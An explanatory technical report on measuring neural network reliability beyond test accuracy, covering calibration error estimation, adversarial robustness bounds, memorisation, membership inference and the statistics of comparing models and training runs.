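# Measuring the reliability of deep networks beyond test accuracy: calibration, adversarial robustness, memorisation and data privacy

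## What test accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Test accuracy, the usual measure of a trained neural network, is the share of examples held out of training that the network gets right. People who rely on a network often also need to know whether its stated confidence can be trusted (calibration), whether a small deliberate change to the input can make it fail (adversarial robustness), what it has stored about individual training examples (memorisation), and what an outsider could find out about those examples (data privacy). Two networks with the same test accuracy can differ on all four.

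### How a network learns to classify

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat", "chicken" or "dog". A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. It multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through further layers that do much the same. Deep networks have many layers and often millions of weights. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest logit.

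Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Here oⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ is the probability of that class. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image with logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's answer is "chicken", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer, is 69%.

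Training sets the weights, starting from random values. For each labelled example, the training program computes the loss, which measures how far off the output was. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The program then computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the chicken picture, the slopes with respect to the three logits are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Each is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for chicken and 0 for the other classes. A step therefore raises the chicken's score and lowers the other two.

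Training directly on accuracy would not work, because a tiny change to the weights almost always leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives no direction. Cross-entropy is smooth, but it keeps falling as confidence in a correct answer rises, so training can increase confidence without improving accuracy. For example, multiplying the three logits above by four raises the confidence from 69% to 99%, while the answer is still "chicken".

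A network's accuracy can improve while the quality of its probabilities gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. During one stretch of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

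Chance also affects training, through the starting weights and the order of the examples. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's pseudorandom number generator, determines both, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give different networks. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as another training setting, whose effect on performance can be small or large depending on the network and the data.

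Language models work the same way. The classes are tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a stretch of text, and the correct class is the token that came next. When a model writes a sentence, it outputs probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each softmax probability applies to a single token, so measuring a model's confidence in a whole answer is a separate and harder problem.

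### What a score of 95% stands for

High accuracy on the training images does not by itself show that a network can classify new ones. A program that stored every training image with its label would score 100% on them by looking up the answers, but it would have to guess the label of any new image. Practitioners therefore use the holdout method, which splits the data into a training set for fitting the weights and a test set for evaluating the trained network.

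Consider an image classifier, invented for illustration along with all its numbers. Someone trains it on 50,000 images and tests it on 10,000 others, and it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 correctly. Its test accuracy is 95%. (The two sizes match those of CIFAR-10, the ten-class sibling of CIFAR-100.)

The 95% is an estimate of the probability that the network correctly labels a new image from the same source, which statisticians call a distribution. The distribution covers the whole process behind the data, including which objects people photographed, which cameras they used and how the images were labelled. If the true accuracy is a and the test set holds n randomly chosen images, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). For the invented classifier, this is about 0.22 percentage points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization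 in Classification* gives the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where 10,000 images leave a margin of error of about one point either way. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images.

This reasoning assumes nothing about what goes on inside the network. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) treats this as central to the whole practice, because it lets researchers compare very different models by the same test. But it also means that the score measures only how often the answers are right.

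Interpreting test accuracy requires assuming that the test images are independent draws from the distribution the user cares about, and often nobody can say precisely what that distribution is. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes an attempt to build a second test set from the same distribution as the first. The best available method was to repeat, as closely as possible, the steps others had used to build the original.

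The test set must also have played no part in producing the network. Yet researchers reuse popular test sets many times; *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) mentions tens of thousands of evaluations on a single test set. Suppose a team tries 20 classifiers on the same test images, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading score. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one misleading score would be 64%. Worse, people design the next classifier after seeing the last one's score, which leaks information about the test set into the design. The damage in practice may be smaller than the theoretical worst case, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, but the formal guarantee no longer holds. A language model may even have trained on text that contains the public test set. To check for this, *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compares accuracy on the public test with accuracy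 on a newly written test that could statistically have come from the same distribution. It attributes any gap too large to be chance to the model's exposure to the public test.

Finally, accuracy measures agreement with the recorded labels, some of which are wrong. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites a label error rate of 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used as a standard test in the field. If 6% of the hypothetical classifier's test labels were wrong, a flawless classifier would score 94%, and a score of 95% would mean that the network had reproduced some of the mistakes.

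### Two networks with the same score

Now suppose that all these conditions hold, and that two networks, A and B, both reach 95% on the 10,000 test images.

Network A reports 99% confidence on every image. At that confidence it should make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 images, but it makes 500, and its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Pixel changes that a person would not notice can change most of its answers. A has also memorised some unusual training examples. One training image shows a frog behind green glass but was mislabelled "truck". A classifies that image as a truck, but would classify it as a frog if the image had not been in the training set.

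Network B reports 99% confidence on 8,000 test images and gets 80 of them wrong. On the other 2,000 it reports 79% and gets 420 wrong. Both confidence figures match its accuracy, and they are useful because a person who rechecks only those 2,000 images will find 420 of the 500 mistakes. B's answers stay the same under the pixel changes that break A, and it labels the frog "frog" despite the incorrect training label. B is an idealisation. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no known method fully defends against adversarial attacks.

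A and B may fail on different images. Each makes 500 mistakes, so if the two sets of mistakes do not overlap, the networks disagree on 1,000 images.

Networks with nearly equal test accuracy can behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Their test accuracies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, yet two networks picked at random disagreed on 16% of the test images. When the researchers tested all 50 on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because the ordinary scores differed by about as much as chance alone would produce and showed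 no clear relation to the scores on pixelated images.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 in each of several settings. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a few points of the best and counted the test images on which at least two of them gave different answers. The share reached about 50%. A single differing network is enough for an image to count, and adding networks can only raise the share, so the 16% for a random pair of ImageNet networks is the better guide to what happens when a company replaces its model with a retrained one.

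### Four properties that accuracy leaves open

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is overconfident, it can miss a patient's disease without passing the case to a doctor. Test accuracy can't reveal this problem because it depends only on whether the answers are correct, not on the network's confidence in them.

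*Adversarial robustness* is a network's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters the input, within stated limits, to make it fail. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites content moderation as a field where this matters, because a user could slightly alter the pixels of a forbidden picture to get it past the filter. An ordinary test set contains no such pictures, and average accuracy over random images matters little here because an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm.

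*Memorisation* is the degree to which a network's behaviour on a particular training example depends on that example having been in the training set. It can do harm when the training data contain errors. For example, if a hospital's training data include an X-ray with the wrong diagnosis, a network that has memorised it may repeat that diagnosis when the same patient returns and has a nearly identical X-ray taken. Test accuracy does not measure memorisation, because the test set leaves out every training example.

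The *data privacy* of a trained network is the limit on what an outsider can learn from it about individual examples in its training data. Suppose a clinic trains a network only on records of patients with HIV. Anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis, even if the network never outputs any of the record.

Memorisation concerns what the model has stored, while privacy concerns what somebody can get out of it, which depends on who they are and what access they have. Network A has memorised the mislabelled frog, but if its owner keeps the network on a locked machine and publishes nothing about its answers, outsiders learn nothing about the frog. A network can also reveal something about an image that it has not memorised, as judged by its right and wrong answers. Suppose a network labels a certain portrait correctly whether or not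 the portrait was in its training set, but with 99% confidence if it trained on the portrait and 97% if it did not. An outsider who has a copy of the portrait and can see the confidence then has a clue to whether the portrait was in the training data.

These four properties are only some of those that could count as reliability, because the word has no settled technical meaning. CSET quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions, and then asks what "as required" means. Corso and colleagues, who scored several hundred models, chose accuracy, calibration, adversarial robustness, performance under distribution shift and the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in training, but left out memorisation and privacy. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, chose nine dimensions,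 including the number of weights, and concede that "well-behaved" is an ill-defined term. Engineers also use "reliability" for resistance to hardware faults, such as a memory error that changes a weight, and people who test AI agents have their own reliability metrics.

Distribution shift, where the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data, overlaps with the four topics of this report. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The two had nearly the same calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type that was absent from training.

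## Designing the experiment before measuring anything

To measure whether a network is "robust" or "private", researchers must first decide what counts as a failure, on which inputs and against which attacker. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the invented classifier that labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, researchers could replace "Is it robust?" with a question that has a numerical answer: if an attacker who knows all its weights changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, on what share of images from the same source does it still give the right label?

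The threat model is the part of the design that sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a robustness claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute it by replacing the image.

### From a question to a quantity

Write r for the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make (8 levels in the example). The quantity is then

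robust accuracy = average over test examples (x, y) of min over |δ| ≤ r of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image and f(x + δ) the network's answer to the changed image. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts as 0 as soon as any allowed change fools the network. The formula has a worst case inside an average. The other three properties combine averages, worst cases and comparisons differently. (Differential privacy, the mathematical form of the privacy question, limits how much one record can change the distribution of trained models.)

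| Property | Average over | Worst case over | Comparison between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Test examples | Nothing | Confidence and the share of correct answers |
| Adversarial robustness | Test examples | Allowed changes to each input | The answer to the changed input and the correct label |
| Memorisation | Training runs | Nothing | Runs with a given training example and runs without it |
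| Differential privacy | Nothing; the randomness of training enters as probabilities | Datasets, records and attackers | The distribution of trained models with a record and without it |

Calibration and robustness are properties of a single trained network, while memorisation and differential privacy are properties of a training procedure, defined by comparing the networks it would produce from different data.

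Random sampling gives a good estimate of a system's average performance but a very poor estimate of its worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it directly.

An average over images can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images that seemed close to the boundary between two classes and gave each the label of the runner-up class. They then trained a network with a standard defence and searched for small changes that would bring back the original label. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded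 on 36.82% of normal images. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since making the network classify a mislabelled cat as "cat" is probably easier than making it classify a normal cat as "dog". Still, anyone who cares about the weakest inputs needs a measure other than robust accuracy, and has to choose it before the test.

### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

Suppose an attack program alters 1,000 test images and the network still classifies 600 of them correctly. Anyone can verify the 400 errors by feeding those altered images to the network. But a better attack might cause errors on the other 600, so robust accuracy on these images is *at most* 60%.

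Verification software can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the network's answer. If it succeeds for 450 of the 1,000 images, and the network labels them correctly, robust accuracy is at least 45%. The true value is then between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator combines the results image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the network classifies 620 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack and 640 under another, but only 560 under both, the figure to report is 56%. Reporting the stronger attack's 62% would count as correct 60 images that the network misclassifies under the other attack.

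For privacy, the bounds are reversed. A successful attack demonstrates a leak, so attacks give a lower bound on leakage, while a proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound. A failed attack is evidence that the training data are safe only if there is separate reason to think the attack was strong.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate is a proof only about the particular images tested. The verification software can also be wrong. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, mention a benchmark of rounding errors on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were incorrect. However, certificates are easy to refute. Jung and Szyller note that a single counterexample inside the certified region is enough, whereas a reported robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures.

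### Random assignment

To measure a training example's effect on a network, an experimenter would ideally compare the same network trained with and without it. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison like a medical trial. Inclusion in the training set is the treatment, and the network's score on the example, such as how well it fits, is the outcome. Any one network is trained either with the example or without it, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed, and the effect has to be estimated by comparing groups.

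In the cleanest design, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record in the training data, and trains a new network for each toss. This can require training hundreds or thousands of networks. To save computation, the experimenter can instead train one network and toss a coin for each of many records. The assignment is still random, but each record's score now depends partly on which other records were included, an effect statisticians call interference. Even and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the correct value under certain conditions, one of which is that single examples have little influence on the trained model. Studies of memorisation use the same logic when they train on random subsets of the data, and *Hubble* (2025) applies it to language models trained with and without inserted passages.

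An outsider studying a finished model cannot randomly choose which documents go into its training set. Researchers usually treat documents from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later documents as non-members. But older and newer documents differ in topic and style, so a membership test may separate them by those differences without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

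Even and colleagues measured how much the choice of non-members matters by training a small language model on half of the titles of the Biden administration's press statements. They scored their membership test by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they were the unused half of the Biden titles, so most of the apparent leak came from differences between the two administrations' prose.

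Even and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the non-members that most resembled members, which brought the figure back to about 0.6. On CIFAR-10 images with an artificial difference in noise, the same correction lowered AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, while a fair comparison gave 0.65. The correction only works if every kind of member has some similar non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further, arguing that nobody can evaluate any such attack without properly sampling cases in which the model did not train on the data. Even and colleagues could check their correction against a held-out half, but outsiders examining a commercial model usually have none, so random assignment before training is much safer.

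### Controls

A positive control is a case where a working test must find something. For adversarial attacks, the obvious control is an undefended network, which a working attack should break almost completely. Carlini and colleagues add that raising the perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and that the attack has a fault if a very large budget does not reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

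An attack that breaks an undefended network can fail on a defended one for technical reasons, such as the defence hiding the gradients the attack follows. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) therefore built a control from the defended network. For each test image, they kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer to separate slightly changed copies of the image from copies changed by the full amount the attack is allowed. The altered network gives the fully changed copies a different answer from the original image, so a successful attack is known to exist. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on this altered network. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues reported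 that stronger attacks broke the other two. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since the real network may be harder to attack than the altered one.

For leakage, the positive control is a canary, an artificial record that the experimenter plants in the training data. If the test misses a random string repeated a thousand times in the data, it is too weak to support conclusions about real records. Canaries generated the same way but left out of training make a good negative control, a case where the test should find nothing.

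Another negative control is to shuffle the labels "member" and "non-member" at random. If an attack still beats guessing, that points to a mistake in the evaluation, such as code that leaks the labels to the attack. Shuffling can't detect that the members are older documents than the non-members, because it mixes old and new documents under both labels. A guesser with no access to the model can detect this. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried such guessers on eight published test sets and beat the best published attack on every one. In one set, WikiMIA, the members were Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 and the non-members were pages from after the start of 2023. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same error rate, a word-count classifier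 identified 94.7% without using any language model, and checking the dates in the text identified 52.3%.

Comparisons between models also need a negative control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between those samples is due to noise or a defect in the method.

### Tuning data and pass criteria

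Most measurements involve some tuning, such as adjusting a network's confidence or choosing the score above which an attack classifies a record as a member of the training set. The evaluator must not use the test data for this either, and so needs one set of examples for tuning and another for the final score. Das and colleagues, for example, fitted their word-count classifiers on 80% of the records and scored them on the other 20%. NIST goes further and withholds test data from developers entirely in a programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

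Tuning a robustness attack on the images it will attack is a legitimate exception, because each success is a real failure of the network however the attacker found it. More tuning can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. The exception does not cover tuning the defence on those images.

The evaluator should also fix the pass criterion before seeing any results. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, fixed its criteria and thresholds in advance. Suppose the owner of the invented classifier wants to replace it with a cheaper network and can tolerate losing half a percentage point of accuracy. A usable rule would be to switch only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below 0.5 points. Switching if there is no significant difference would be a bad rule, because a small enough test almost never produces a significant difference.

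### How precise is the score?

The invented classifier's score on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.22 points, so its 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about ±0.4 points. Attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on fewer images. A robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images has an interval of about ±3 points, and narrowing it to ±1 would take about 9,200 images. This interval covers only the random variation from choosing images. A stronger attack could reduce the accuracy further, so the result supports an upper limit of about 63% but no lower limit.

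On the same 10,000 images, the cheaper network scores 94.6%, 0.4 points below the original. The networks differ in correctness on 200 images, with only the original right on 120 and only the cheaper one right on 80. There are two ways to judge the difference.

- *Unpaired*, as if each network had faced its own set of images. The standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.23²), or about 0.31 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.
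- *Paired*, using only the 200 images where the networks differ. If the networks were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 images. The actual gap is 40, so z is about 2.8, which chance would produce about one time in 200.

Pairing helps because it cancels out the difficulty of images that are hard for both networks. The paired interval for the loss is about 0.1 to 0.7 points. The cheaper network is almost certainly worse, and fails the owner's rule because the loss could exceed half a point. If the owner had set no rule, somebody could have reported the same data as a loss of "only 0.4 points".

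The same arithmetic gives the sample size in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level, the test needs about 7.85 × V / d² examples, where V is the variance of the per-example difference. For these two networks, that is about 9,800 images with pairing and about 48,000 per network without it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a common mistake in this calculation. Three of the five formulas and tools it checked return the sample size for one group only, and adjusting that figure for correlation in the obvious way gives half the number needed. In its example, which compares models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, the correct number is 1,028 questions.

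Language models add another source of noise, since they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the variation in answers. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the second part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

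All these formulas assume independent examples. Ten photographs of the same truck, or ten rewordings of one question, carry less information than ten separate examples, so the evaluator should treat each group as a unit. Comparing many models also requires a correction for multiple tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, offers two corrections and applies one to every pair of models, including pairs the user may not have planned to report. Ten models make 45 pairs, and under Holm's method, one of the two, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.0011, so the one-in-200 result above would not pass.

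Many evaluators skip all of this. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 software packages for running model evaluations and found that only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty of their scores. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated that in 86% of the medical image classification papers it analysed, the claim to outperform earlier methods had more than a 5% probability of being false.

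### Variation between training runs

The comparison above, between two finished networks, is the right one for the owner, who will use one of them. A researcher who says that one *training method* is better than another makes a broader claim, which needs several runs of each method because a different random seed would have produced a different network.

The effect of the random seed depends on what is being measured. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. Their average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. When Jordan split the test images into halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Most of the variation was due to chance differences on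 particular images, and the estimated standard deviation of the networks' *true* accuracy was just 0.033 points. Picking the best of many seeds would therefore have raised the test score but barely improved accuracy on new images.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed to the standard error of a comparison:

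SE² = SE²(test examples) + s²(A) + s²(B)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. More test images shrink only the first term. If both seed deviations are 1 point, the standard error never falls below 1.4 points, so a 1-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better, however large the test set. Averaging ten runs of each method would lower that minimum to 0.45 points. Sanchez and colleagues took their 1 point from medical studies with at most 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds may be the kind of luck that Jordan describes. They say the figure may be too high for large test sets. With Jordan's 0.033 points instead, the paired z of 2.8 would fall only to 2.7.

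Jordan's reassuring result has exceptions. True accuracy varied much more between seeds on images unlike the training data, and when fine-tuning was unstable. The standard deviation was 2.08 points for the language model BERT-Large, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses repeated runs of an unchanged training recipe as the control condition, and reports that the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

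Robustness can vary far more than accuracy from one trained network to another. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to certify each on the same 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while at the perturbation budget with the widest spread, the share of images certified had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. Sampling 100 images would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reported gains of 2 to 10 points, all without confidence intervals. However, Le and Cao trained their networks without any step meant to make certification easier, so the spread may be smaller for the methods in those papers.

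A network that is more robust because of its random seed can also be more robust on new images. On MNIST, networks that did well on 50 of the images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97, though on photographs of Mars the correlation fell as low as 0.31. An owner may therefore choose the most robust of ten networks using one set of images and report its score on another. That score measures the robustness of the chosen network, not of the training method in general.

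*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compared language models with the same differential privacy guarantee and found that changing only the random seed shifted measured leakage about half as much as changing the training settings did.

Three runs are a common choice but give very wide intervals. The 95% interval for an average difference is about ±2.5 standard deviations with three pairs of runs and ±0.7 with ten. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image recognition system over three seeds and found a difference of 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. Under the half-point rule set for the invented classifier, this interval would be too wide to call the two versions equivalent.

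## Measuring the calibration of a classifier

Calibration takes the least work to measure of the four properties, because the evaluator needs only the test labels and the network's predicted probabilities, with no attacker and no retraining. The difficulty is statistical, since the usual score depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions, and a useless classifier can get a perfect score.

### Three definitions

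Suppose a network gives an image the probabilities p₁, …, p_K for K classes. Its confidence c is the largest of them. There are three common definitions of calibration:

- *Top-label*: P(the answer is correct | c = p) = p, for every confidence p.
- *Classwise*: P(the label is j | pⱼ = p) = p, for every class j and every probability p.
- *Full*: P(the label is j | p₁, …, p_K) = pⱼ, for every class j and every list of probabilities.

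Full calibration implies both top-label and classwise calibration. Top-label calibration can hide errors that cancel between classes. Say a network always reports 60% confidence, answers "cat" on half the images and "dog" on the other half, and is right 70% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second. It is right 60% of the time overall, so it is top-label calibrated, but it is underconfident when it answers "cat" and overconfident when it answers "dog". Classwise calibration rules this out, but it still allows errors that depend on the probabilities given to the other classes. Of the images with a 60% probability of "cat", 70% could be cats when "dog" is the second most likely class and 50% when "frog" is.

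Top-label calibration is enough for a user who sees only the network's answer and its confidence. A doctor who wants to rule out a disease that is not the network's first answer needs calibration under one of the other two definitions. All three definitions involve only probabilities and outcomes, so they also apply to networks trained with differential privacy, and to language models that state their confidence in words, once someone converts the words to numbers.

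### Expected calibration error

The true top-label calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the probability of being right:

average of |P(correct | c) − c|

Nobody can compute this directly from a test set, because nearly every image has its own confidence, such as 0.9137, and a single image cannot show how often the network is right at that confidence. The usual solution is to sort the predictions into m bins by confidence and compare averages:

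ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence. For example, take 1,000 predictions in three groups:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

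The ECE is 0.065, which some papers write as 6.5%. Subtracting overall accuracy (79.5%) from average confidence (85%) gives only 0.055, because the underconfidence in the last bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the others. The *maximum* calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and a calibrated network follows the diagonal. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, therefore prints the distribution of confidences above the diagram.

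### Why a perfect network does not score zero

A perfectly calibrated network has a true calibration error of zero, but its expected ECE on a finite sample is above zero. Suppose the network's confidences are all close to 0.8, and 1,000 of its predictions are sorted into 15 bins of equal size, about 67 in each. The expected accuracy in a bin is 80%, but the observed accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 67), or 0.049. ECE takes absolute values, so a bin that is too high by chance does not cancel one that is too low. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected ECE is about 0.039. With 10,000 predictions it is about 0.012.

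In general, a calibrated network with confidences close to p has an expected ECE of about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) · m / n)

Even if the hypothetical classifier were calibrated, with confidences near 0.95, its expected calibration error on the 10,000 test images would be about 0.007 with 15 bins and 0.017 with 100 bins.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, using confidences distributed like those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The 15-bin ECE was systematically far above zero. They also compared ways of choosing between three recalibration methods for ten real networks. Selecting by the usual ECE gave the best method for three of the ten networks, while selecting by a less biased estimator gave it for seven. However, they judged which method was best using curves they had fitted to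 the data.

Binning also biases the estimate downwards, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions at 0.82 confidence, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's gap is zero, although the true gap is 0.10 at both confidence levels. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but increases the noise.

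The noise is smaller for more accurate networks, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, and this can distort comparisons. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for one family of image networks. The more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

Several remedies keep the bins:

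- *Equal-mass bins* hold the same number of predictions each. Networks tend to give most images a confidence near 100%, so bins of equal width put most predictions in one bin and leave others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins.
- *More bins for more data.* A fixed number of bins never converges to the true error. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites work showing that it can if the number of bins grows with the sample. Roelofs and colleagues add bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily from each bin to the next.
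- *Debiased estimators* work with squared gaps and subtract the part that chance would produce, roughly acc_b(1 − acc_b) / n_b in each bin. In the last group of the table, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0024. A gap of 5 points in 100 predictions is thus no evidence of miscalibration.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the correction changed how many bins a recalibration method appeared able to use while keeping calibration error below 1.5%. The uncorrected estimate allowed only 15 bins, while the debiased one allowed 100. Using 15 bins instead of 100 raised the squared error of the predictions by 13%.

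A bootstrap interval shows how much the score varies. The evaluator draws n predictions from the test set with replacement, recomputes the ECE, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95%. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can estimate the score's variance but not its bias. Resampling also adds bias here, because each resample adds noise to the bins on top of the noise already in the test set. The calibrated network above scored about 0.039 on 1,000 examples. Its resampled scores would average about 0.055, and the interval would exclude the true value of zero.

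An evaluator can use a simulation to test whether the network is miscalibrated at all. The simulation keeps the network's confidences but replaces each outcome with a random draw that is "correct" with probability equal to the confidence. Computing the ECE over many such simulations shows what scores a calibrated network with the same confidences would get. For the table above, these scores average about 0.014, so most of the measured ECE of 0.065 is due to miscalibration rather than chance.

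### A tiny change that moves the score from 0 to 0.49

Even with unlimited data and no bins, the true calibration error can jump when a network's predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu (2025) give an example equivalent to this one in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a network gives every photograph a 50% probability of "cat". It is perfectly calibrated. If the probability changes to 51% for every cat and 49% for every dog, the true calibration error rises from zero to 0.49, because all the photographs at 51% are cats and none of those at 49% are. The binned score after this change depends on the number of equal-width bins. It is 0.49 with an even number, but zero with an odd number below 50, because both groups then fall into the middle bin.

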